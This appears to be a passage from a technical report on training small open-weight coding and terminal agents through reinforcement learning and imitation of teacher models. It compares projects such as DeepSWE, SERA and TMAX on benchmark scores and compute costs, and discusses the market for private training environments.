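After 200 training steps, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23 to 42.2 per cent, averaged over 16 runs with one attempt per task. Together AI's headline figure of 59 per cent comes from attempting each task 16 times and submitting one patch, chosen using a model trained to recognise correct patches and tests written by another model. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 71 per cent of tasks, which is the highest score a perfect selector could have reached. The 42.2 per cent figure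 is the better measure of what the training achieved, because extra attempts make the agent more expensive to use and leave its weights unchanged.

The team also tried RL on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, but the model often failed every attempt at a task and improved little. They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate Claude and then applied RL, but RL brought no improvement after 100 steps.

In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same starting model and a similar set of 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. RL alone raised their model's score from 24.4 to 39.4 per cent, at less than half the cost of earlier models with similar scores. Their software sped up the process 1.55 times by preparing containers and grading finished attempts while the chips worked on other attempts. They also gave the agent a better tool for navigating the code, so more of its attempts succeeded and the model needed fewer of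 them to learn.

### SERA: two attempts by one teacher

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built SERA with 32 chips and a core team of three. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SERA* that RL would have been difficult for a team this small because it needs software to coordinate rollouts, grading and weight updates. They wanted a method that could produce training data from any repository, with or without tests.

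In the calendar library, the method would work like this:

1. The software picks a function at random, such as the one that adds months to a date, and one of 51 kinds of bug. It tells a teacher model that the function has a bug of that kind, although it may not. The teacher explores the code and makes a change, which may be a repair or just a tidier version of the code. The resulting patch is P1.
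2. The teacher reads the record of its own work and writes a description of the change, in the style of a GitHub pull request.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only this description and tries to reproduce the change. The resulting patch is P2.

The software then compares the two patches line by line:

r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

r is the fraction of P1's changed lines that also appear in P2. If P1 changes eight lines, and P2 contains six of those and three others, then r = 6/8 = 0.75. The three extra lines don't lower r. But if the teacher fixes the same problem correctly with entirely different code, r is 0.

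Shen and colleagues call this check *soft verification*. They call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if r is between 0 and 1, and unverified if r is 0. They can then select trajectories by r and train a smaller model, the student, to imitate them.

SERA still needs environments. The teacher worked in containers holding 121 of the projects that the SWE-smith team had collected, where it could run the code. But SERA doesn't need a grader, so developers don't have to get a project's old tests to run reliably.

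The final model, SERA-32B, was trained to imitate about 25,000 trajectories from the open-weight model GLM-4.6. It solved 49.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when it could read 32,000 tokens at once, and 54.2 per cent with 64,000. DeepSWE solved 42.2 per cent when Together AI tested it with 64,000 tokens, so SERA-32B's 54.2 per cent is the fairer figure to compare, though the harnesses differed.

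SERA-32B depends heavily on its harness. Shen and colleagues connected it to Claude Code through a program that translates between the model's tools and Claude Code's. They found that small formatting differences could send the model into loops, such as repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly.

### Where the 26-fold saving comes from

Shen and colleagues report that SERA is 26 times cheaper than RL. The RL run behind this figure is SkyRL-Agent, which took 4,601 H100-hours, or $9,202 at $2 per hour. To estimate what SERA would cost at the same score, they trained models on between 400 and 16,000 trajectories and fitted a curve to the results:

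score = c − a × cost^(−b)

Here c is the ceiling that the score approaches as spending grows, about 70 per cent, and a and b determine how quickly it gets there. The curve reaches SkyRL-Agent's 39.4 per cent at $352, about one twenty-sixth of $9,202.

The table adds rough numbers of rollouts. For the RL runs, these are the number of steps multiplied by 512.

| Run | Score (%) | Rollouts trained on | H100-hours | Cost |
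|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent | 39.4 | 64,000 | 4,601 | $9,202 |
| DeepSWE | 42.2 | 102,000 | 9,180 | $18,360 |
| SERA, from the curve | 39.4 | 1,900 | 176 | $352 |
| SERA, measured | 44.0 | 7,400 | 691 | $1,382 |
| SERA, measured | 46.6 | 16,000 | 1,494 | $2,987 |

A rollout cost about the same in all three projects, between $0.14 and $0.19 including the weight updates. SERA was cheaper because it needed only about 1,900 rollouts, instead of 64,000, to reach the same score. In RL, the model gets one number for a whole attempt, while in imitation it gets a target for every token the teacher wrote.

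The factor of 26 is approximate. SERA's measured averages were 38.9 per cent at $280 and 39.7 per cent at $560, which would put the saving between 16-fold and 33-fold. The cost breakdown also has no separate entry for the teacher's first attempt, which the second attempt requires. If Shen and colleagues left out that cost, the saving falls to about 15-fold. A team could avoid this extra cost by training on both attempts, and a mixture of the two worked almost as well in the SERA experiments.

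The claim that SERA passed earlier open results for about $2,000, or 960 chip-hours (40 chip-days), is well supported. In the table, a model that cost $1,382 already beats DeepSWE.

The other headline figure, $9,000 to match a strong open-weight model such as Mistral's Devstral-Small-2, is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from a fitted curve, well beyond the largest run on that curve. For GLM-4.5-Air running on a team's own chips, one appendix puts the predicted cost of matching Devstral at $15,000 and another puts it at $47,000. The result for SERA-32B itself is better evidence. It scores 49.5 per cent, statistically level with Devstral's 50.0, and its trajectories would cost about $4,300 at the price Shen and colleagues list for GLM-4.6 through a hosted service. But the two models are level only with 32,000 tokens of context. With 64,000, Devstral leads by 59.1 to 54.2 per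 cent, probably in part because SERA never trained on texts longer than 32,000 tokens.

### Learning from unchecked work

Most public coding tasksets exist because their creators put great effort into tests. To measure how much verification matters for imitation, Shen and colleagues trained student models on trajectories with different values of r, using up to 7,400 trajectories for each model. Models trained on unverified trajectories did about as well as those trained on hard-verified ones. Their explanation is that even a failed attempt can teach skills such as finding the relevant file and turning an intention into an edit.

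The experiment is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. "Hard-verified" means the teacher made the same change twice, but nobody checked whether the change was correct. The differences between thresholds were also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), and with three random seeds per condition, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

Comparisons with data checked by tests support the conclusion more directly. With the same starting model, the same teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 4,776 trajectories each, SERA's hard-verified data gave 30.0 per cent and SWE-smith's 25.3. Against BugPilot, another method that checks its data with tests, SERA scored 48.5 to 49.9 per cent with slightly fewer trajectories. These results depend on the starting model, though, as SWE-smith's data had given 32.6 per cent with the older Qwen2.5-32B.

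Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, found something similar at Nvidia with command-line tasks that do have tests. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Trajectories kept | Number | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1 |
| Only those that the teacher finished | 104,603 | 6.7 |
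| All | 264,207 | 12.4 |

The unfiltered set was three times as large as the set that passed, so the failed attempts may have helped only by adding data. But a developer faces the same choice between keeping all the rollouts and training on fewer, because discarding failures means losing rollouts already paid for.

The teacher's reasoning mattered much more than the correctness of its patches. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and kept only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41.0 to 23.0 per cent, slightly below the 24.4 it scored before training. Companies often hide the full reasoning of their closed models, so an open-weight teacher can be more useful than a closed one of equal ability. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, but a student trained on about 4,900 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air scored 38.5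 per cent, compared with 30.0 for one trained on a similar number from Claude.

### How far a student can follow its teacher

Shen and colleagues write that a student's performance is "largely bounded" by its teacher's. Their results on SWE-bench Verified, all with 32,000 tokens of context, fit this:

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5 | 31.7 |
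| Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.6 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.5-Air | 50.5 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 60.8 | 49.5 |

The small student did equally well with either teacher, so its size probably limited its score. The larger student did better with GLM-4.6, but it also saw more examples. With 16,000 trajectories from each teacher, the scores were half a point apart. A small laboratory may therefore gain little from a more expensive teacher until it can afford tens of thousands of trajectories.

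A model trained on a single project can sometimes match its teacher on that project. Shen and colleagues trained separate models, each on 8,000 trajectories from one project, for about $1,300 each. With 32,000 tokens of context, the model for the web framework Django solved 52.2 per cent of that project's test tasks, compared with 51.2 per cent for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. The model for the mathematics library Sympy also did slightly better than the teacher, while the one for the documentation tool Sphinx did worse. With 64,000 tokens, the teacher did better on all three projects.

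This is still useful to a company with a private code base and few tests, since it can train a specialist model without sending its code to anyone. But all three projects are public, and Qwen3-32B had probably seen their code in pre-training, so a private project might give different results.

A developer who wants to surpass the best available teacher has no model to imitate, and Shen and colleagues say that RL may then be the only way forward. They also suspect that checking will matter more once a student has learned the basic skills and fails mainly because its repairs are wrong, but they could not test this at their scale. Cheap imitation thus helps a developer approach the level of published models, but further progress by this method depends on other companies publishing better ones.

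### RL after imitation

Prime Intellect has applied RL to GLM-4.5-Air, one of SERA's teachers. Its two-day run, published in July 2026, used Scale-SWE tasks and six H200 servers. This took a quarter of DeepSWE's chip-hours, though the H200 is a somewhat better chip. The company's charts appear to show that the model solved between 40 and 55 per cent of test tasks on the first attempt over about 1,000 steps, ending at 52. Prime Intellect doesn't name the test, so these figures can't be compared with SERA's. If the gain is real, copying GLM-4.5-Air could not have produced it.

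RL can improve a model after imitation, although Together AI failed to achieve this with a Claude-trained model. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used public tasksets to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Imitating successful trajectories from two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 6 to 57.8 per cent. RL with real test runs then raised it to 61.4. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more from RL, rising from 27.6 to 33.4 per cent.

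Part of the difference may come from how the projects treated unfinished attempts. Early in Song and colleagues' RL stage, about a fifth of attempts reached a limit before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing and revising its own tests. About 24 per cent of those attempts had solved the task. DeepSWE's software would have ignored them all. Song and colleagues submitted the unfinished patch automatically and gave half the usual reward if it passed, so the model learned from the successful patch but still earned more reward for finishing within the limit.

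For the larger model, imitation provided over 90 per cent of the total gain. RL brought a small improvement and required running containers throughout training, so it makes sense for a developer with little money to start with imitation and add RL only if the last few points are worth the cost.

### Terminal agents and newer starting models

SERA's advantage over RL was found in experiments with Qwen3, a family of models from 2025. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *TMAX* that training on existing sets of terminal trajectories raised Qwen3-8B's scores by up to 9 points but lowered those of Qwen3's successor, Qwen3.5, by up to 10. A model can get worse by imitating examples of lower quality than its own work. Ivison and colleagues therefore used RL alone.

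They generated 13,565 terminal tasks and published them with the models and code. Each training run took one to two days on eight servers with H100 chips. They applied the same recipe to models of four sizes. Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier test, has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89. All scores are percentages:

| Starting model | Lite, before | Lite, after | 2.1, before | 2.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
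| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6 | 54.3 | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 | 65.6 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.2 | 77.4 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

The middle two models gained about nine points on the harder test, while the largest gained almost nothing. Ivison and colleagues attribute the largest model's small gain to the strength of Qwen3.6, which leaves less room for improvement. They also did not tune the recipe for each model size, so it might need adjusting for a larger model. Even without training, the 27-billion-parameter model scores 14 points higher than the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

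The 9-billion-parameter model also improved on a type of task and in harnesses that were not part of its training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2 to 55.3 per cent, slightly above that of SERA-32B, which has more than three times as many parameters. It also gained at least eight points in three unfamiliar harnesses. Yu and colleagues had found much weaker transfer between harnesses, but with an older model and different tasks.

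Sandboxes are a large expense at this scale. If each server had eight chips, a run used between 1,500 and 3,100 chip-hours, or roughly $3,100 to $6,100 at SERA's price of $2 per chip-hour. Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting sandboxes from Daytona, a commercial provider, would have cost another $3,150. Amazon's sandboxes had cost less than 4 per cent as much as its chips. Smaller models need less chip time per rollout, so sandboxes account for a larger share of the cost. Ivison and colleagues built their own sandbox system instead of renting. They found that making it more reliable could let a run continue smoothly to 1,000 steps rather than collapse after 300.

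The choice of tasks also mattered. Ivison and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 12 other public tasksets. Training on TerminalTraj lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5 to 15.9 per cent. Training on SWE-smith instead raised it to 27.3 per cent, although SWE-smith contains no terminal tasks and had been of little use for DeepSWE. The scores from the best few tasksets were too close to rank them.

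The quality of the graders also made a difference. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their tasks, and it flagged 76 per cent for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11 per cent for giving away the answer in the starting files. The same model then repaired the tasks. Training raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite to 59.8 per cent with the original tasks and 65.6 per cent with the repaired ones. On the harder test, the difference was 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

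Gemini 3 Pro had written these tasks, so RL on them still relied on a stronger model. To test whether that was necessary, Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B generate, check and repair 3,100 tasks by itself, then trained it on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose to 27.3 per cent, a gain about three-quarters as large as that from the larger set. The researchers suggest that writing a task can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle. A developer could then keep training without a stronger model, but would still have to pay for the rollouts that RL requires.

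## What frontier developers have that the public stock lacks

Small teams like those behind SERA and TMAX train on tasks that anyone can download. Frontier companies can use the same tasks, but they also buy and build private ones. Publishing more environments would help small developers catch up if those private tasks explain the companies' lead, but it would help much less if the lead comes from compute and better starting models.

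### What a private task costs

The prices below come from Barber and Denain's 18 interviews, published by early 2026, except for the website copy, which they take from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task (rare) | about $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product, such as Slack | about $300,000 |
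| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred copies would cost about $6 million, which is a lot for a university group but little compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

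The usual estimate of the compute spent on each task is $2,400. It comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay published by Mechanize, a company that sells environments:

- one training run: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480
- five runs using the same task: 5 × $480 = $2,400

This was an August 2025 forecast for the following year. At the time, attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 for all five runs. The token price is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which is probably more than a company pays to run its own model. Erdil and colleagues argue from these numbers that a developer who will spend thousands of dollars on compute for a task should not save money by buying a bad task.

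For a small developer, the same argument favours cheap tasks. Rollouts in the SERA, DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent projects cost $0.14 to $0.19 each, so the 320 rollouts in Mechanize's estimate would cost about $45 to $60. Few small teams would pay $2,000 for a task if they planned to spend only $60 on compute for it. OpenSWE's environments cost about $163 each after selection, slightly below the bottom of the private price range, and later users get them free.

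The private market has kept growing. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91 per cent of that came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces, while seeking a valuation of $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor also sells other training data and evaluations, so only part of its revenue comes from environments.

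Chinese developers also buy training data. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) quotes prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of an office task. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes gave no separate figure for environments.

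### Domain, length, grading and secrecy

Coding and search make up more than 90% of the 365,000 tasks in Prime Intellect's collection. Private sellers cover both areas, along with finance, law, medicine and general office work. Unlike open-source projects, banks do not publish their work, so someone has to pay professionals to reconstruct material such as the emails and spreadsheets behind an acquisition.

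Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds finance environments, has four of the five leading closed American laboratories as customers, according to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million, Counts Four Top U.S. AI Labs*. In one of its test tasks, the agent revises a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal's terms change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions and leave the other clauses alone. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51 per cent across 88 such tasks. The public stock has few tasks like this. Calendar Gym and General Agent's day spa environment test office skills, but with small databases and short requests.

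Private tasks also tend to be longer. Erdil and colleagues estimated that an attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task takes about 20,000 tokens, a fifth of the length they reported for frontier tasks in 2025. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training frontier models. At that rate, tasks would have to become 8 to 16 times as complex in two years. Wu profits if customers believe this, but it is plausible that tasks must get harder as models improve. A two-year-old public task may still be hard enough to train a small model.

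It is much less clear that private graders are better. Some are more detailed. Surge AI, another data company, checks each office task against a list of separate criteria, so an agent can earn credit for meeting eight out of ten. But one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that when suppliers copy websites, "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website". Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, with the people doing the work receiving 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5 per cent of the delivery was careful work, and the rest was padding.

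Large developers test the data they buy by training a model with and without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. A small developer who downloads 20 public tasksets also doesn't know which ones will help, but rarely has enough compute for 20 trial runs. Published comparisons like the one in *TMAX* are therefore especially valuable to small developers.

Companies keep environments secret partly to hide what they are training their models to do. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of other developers' training data. However, it prevents outsiders from auditing the graders. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym's graders and found that 55 per cent of its tasks were faulty, but outsiders cannot check whether the share in private collections is lower.

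Frontier companies also have assets that nobody sells. They see how customers use their products, and they train their models in their own harnesses. Kourabi and Patel add that these companies save the trajectories from earlier runs and reuse them in later stages of training.

### What developers of large open-weight models disclose

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its model, gives unusually exact counts of the tasks used for agent training:

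| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Code repair | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from GitHub |
| Calculation and data analysis in code | 5,908 | Real code interpreter | Taken from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments | Written by models |

DeepSeek's tasks add up to about 85,000. Prime Intellect's collection holds roughly four times as many, even counting only tasks that pass the available checks, and OpenSWE alone has nearly twice as many repair tasks as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's repair tasks are more varied, covering at least eight programming languages to OpenSWE's one, Python. Still, a small developer can now download more agent tasks than DeepSeek used for a model that came close to the best closed models in late 2025.

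The compute was much harder to match. DeepSeek spent over 10 per cent as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and reports that the model kept improving as the RL budget grew. DeepSeek's paper attributes open models' lag on complex tasks to too little post-training compute, an inefficient way of processing long texts, and weaker generalisation by agents. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending only about 5 per cent as much on post-training as on pre-training. They put Google's share for Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5 per cent, so a model with a low share can still be strong if its pre-training was large.

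Moonshot AI and Z.ai are less precise about their environments. Kourabi and Patel report that Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000 environment instances at once. They also believe that both companies bought environments from Surge AI, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If they are right, small developers already benefit indirectly from some private environments, because both models have open weights and SERA's student model learned from GLM-4.6.

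DeepSeek's general tasks are meant to be hard to solve and easy to check. In one, the agent plans a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the spending limits for the second day depend on the price of that night's hotel. A program can check a finished plan quickly, but the agent has to search a huge number of combinations to find one that works. On a sample of 50 general tasks, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12 per cent and the best closed model solved 62 per cent. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Making all 100 attempts at each of the 4,417 tasks it kept would take about 440,000 rollouts, over four times as many as DeepSWE's whole RL run.

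### Why hard tasks teach a weak model little

A developer who somehow obtained the frontier companies' hardest tasks might be unable to use them. In GRPO, only groups with mixed results teach the model anything. If the model solves a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Here p^G is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)^G is the chance that every attempt fails. Dividing G by the result gives the average number of rollouts needed for one useful group. For groups of 16:

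| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed result | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 58 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 64 attempts per group, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries gets a mixed result 6 per cent of the time, but each group uses four times as many rollouts as a group of 16, so the model still needs about 1,000 rollouts per useful group. When successes are rare, a useful group takes roughly 1/p rollouts whatever the group size, where p is the model's success rate.

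DeepSWE trained on 64 tasks per step. If a model succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, getting 64 useful groups would take about 64,000 rollouts, as many as SkyRL-Agent used in its whole run. Even at $0.14 to $0.19 per rollout, one step would cost about $9,000 to $12,000. A better starting model that solved the same tasks 2 per cent of the time would need a seventeenth as many rollouts. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees set their minimum success rate at one in 64 or 128 attempts, and at those rates a useful group takes about 130 rollouts or fewer.

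Surge AI ran into this problem with its own office tasks, which take 25 to 40 or more turns. Given four attempts at each training task, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B earned a reward at least once on 16.8 per cent of the tasks, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on only 2.4 per cent. If every task were equally hard, the success rates per attempt would be about 4.5 and 0.6 per cent, and the smaller model would need about seven times as many rollouts to get the same number of successes on the same tasks.

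Surge AI used two remedies with the larger model. It applied SFT before RL, which made more tasks solvable, and it replaced the pass-or-fail reward with the fraction of criteria met. With partial credit, the share of tasks that produced any reward rose to 82.7 per cent. SFT needs good trajectories, however, and partial credit needs a grader with separate criteria. Partial credit also rewards an agent for the easy parts of a job. Before RL, Surge AI's model often read all the right documents for a library catalogue but never wrote the file the user had asked for.

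A public collection can help a weak model by including tasks of many difficulties, so that there are always some the model solves occasionally. As the model improves, tasks it used to fail every time become useful. Ordinary public tasks that are now too easy for frontier models are well suited to training weaker ones.

### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer serves

Most of the small projects report their results on SWE-bench Verified, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. When OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, it had audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found material problems in 59.4 per cent of them, according to Huxiu's account of the data companies. That is 82 tasks, so even if all the others were sound, about one task in six would be faulty. OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen some of the tasks in training. Once agents solve around 80 per cent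 of the tasks, a higher score may show only that an agent guessed what a faulty test required or remembered the maintainers' fix.

The test also compresses differences between models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives scores for six models from late 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tool-Decathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 77.2 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
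| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Closed | 76.2 | 54.2 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Closed | 74.9 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 73.1 | 46.4 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 71.3 | 35.7 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax M2 | Open | 69.4 | 30.0 | 16.0 |

The six models are within 8 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but 24 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 23 on Tool-Decathlon, which tests the use of many software tools. Kimi K2 Thinking is 6 points behind Claude on SWE-bench Verified but solves fewer than half as many tasks on Tool-Decathlon. DeepSeek's model scored 46.4 on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code and 39.3 in the benchmark's usual harness with reasoning switched off, so the set-up explains some of the spread.

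SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing two training sets used with the same model. In Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, Qwen3-32B reached 59.4 per cent after imitating trajectories from a published set of 258,000, several points above SERA-32B, which is the same model trained on different data. This suggests that the new trajectories are useful for training. The model's score is about three-quarters of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative capability.

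### The gap in late 2026

No demanding test has comparable published scores for the small-budget agents, the best open-weight models and the newest closed ones. The Remote Labor Index, made of real freelance projects, and FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a maintainer would accept the agent's code, would separate the three groups well, but DeepSWE, SERA and TMAX reported results on neither. Estimating the gap therefore requires combining tests that each cover two of the groups.

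OSWorld comes closest to covering all three. Yan, Jiao and colleagues' small agent solved 25.5 per cent of the original tasks, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 solved 73.1 per cent of the repaired ones and the closed Claude Fable 5 solved 86.0 per cent. The small agent trails the best open model by much more than that model trails the closed one.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best TMAX agent solved 43.9 per cent of tasks. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solves 50.6 per cent with no further training, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). GLM-5.2 is stronger still, and has the highest score on this test among the open-weight models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). A developer with enough memory to run a large open model gains more by downloading one than by training a small model.

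The gap between open and closed models depends on the kind of work. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, beats two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of banking customer service, though GPT-5.6 is older than GPT-6 Astra. In advanced science, it is well behind closed models. In web research, *QUEST* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter open model trained on artificial tasks approaches or surpasses closed agents on eight tests. Search is one of the areas best covered by public tasks, and its environments are cheap to build.

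The gap is much larger in long cyber attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading American models in a multi-step scenario. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, finished six or seven times in ten.

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task had 30 steps and any failure ended it, an agent that got each step right 98.6 per cent of the time would finish about 65 per cent of its attempts, while one that was right 92.6 per cent of the time would finish 10 per cent. An open model only three or four months behind the frontier can therefore seem close on short tests and still fail most long tasks.

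### Missing environments, or missing compute and starting models

The best evidence that environments are what is missing comes from companies that sell them. Mercor trained two open models on 1,928 tasks written by consultants, bankers and lawyers, then tested them on 480 tasks from companies that did not appear in training. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's score rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overtook Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from late 2025. Earlier, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's tasks nearly doubled another open model's score on the same test.

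Mercor concludes that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12. But those 10 to 12 points come from the tasks, the rollouts and the algorithm together, so they don't show the effect of data alone. Mercor also wrote both the training tasks and the test, which share a format. The models also improved in a different harness and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so they learned more than the format. Broken software caused some of the apparent lack of ability. For example, one tool for editing slides returned an empty result even when it had worked. Repairing such faults and improving the harness raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.74 to 28.69 per cent before any training.

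Surge AI's results also support this. After SFT and RL on its office tasks, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.6 points on the public test Toolathlon and came within about a point of GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Surge AI's training collection is named after that test, so the two may be closely related, and GPT-5.5 scores higher at full effort. More surprisingly, Surge AI reports that the same model's coding improved when it was trained on office work, although none of the training tasks involved coding. The Chinese laboratories' spending is further evidence, since they can download every public environment yet reportedly pay American data companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that this data has powered their models and that Washington should stop the sales.

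Some evidence suggests that plentiful tasks aren't enough without compute and a strong starting model. Public repair tasks now outnumber DeepSeek's, but nobody has used them on a small budget to train an agent near the frontier. In *TMAX*, the largest starting model did better before training than the smaller ones did after it. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them for 18 months through post-training and more RL compute. This shows how far a developer can take an existing base model, but OpenAI was also buying environments throughout that period, so the effect of compute can't be separated from that of tasks.

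A compute gap might matter less with time. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 and a rival whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The error that remains after pre-training falls ever more slowly as compute grows, so the rival's advantage first widens and then shrinks. Under their main assumptions, the advantage peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was enough for a leading model, or about ten years after with an older estimate of how performance scales. However, the argument concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it holds for RL, where developers can keep making new and harder tasks.

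For code repair, compute and the starting model now seem to limit small developers more than the supply of environments does, because they already have more tasks than they have the compute to use. For finance, law and other office work, there are so few public environments that the shortage probably does limit developers, at least those whose starting model can occasionally solve such tasks. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same starting model with the same number of rollouts, one on private tasks and the other on public ones. Neither Mercor nor Surge AI reports that comparison.

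## How much compute the runs used, set against proposed caps

Most proposed compute caps are set in FLOP, but most of the training projects report chips and days. By a rough conversion, the small coding agents' training falls below the threshold of every proposed ban, and only INTELLECT-3's comes near one. However, training the models that these projects started from took hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the small agents' own training, and some caps would have prohibited it.

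### From chip-hours to FLOP

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Scher and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The H200 has the same peak speed and more memory. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that a run achieves, which is always below 100 per cent because chips wait for memory, for one another and for slow rollouts. The middle estimate below assumes 30 per cent. For DeepSWE, which Together AI trained for six days on 64 H100s, this gives:

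9,180 chip-hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Run | Chip-hours | FLOP at 5% | FLOP at 30% | FLOP at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, enough to match DeepSWE | 960 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| GLM-4.5-Air, two-day RL run | 2,304 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²¹ |
| SkyRL-Agent | 4,601 | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² |
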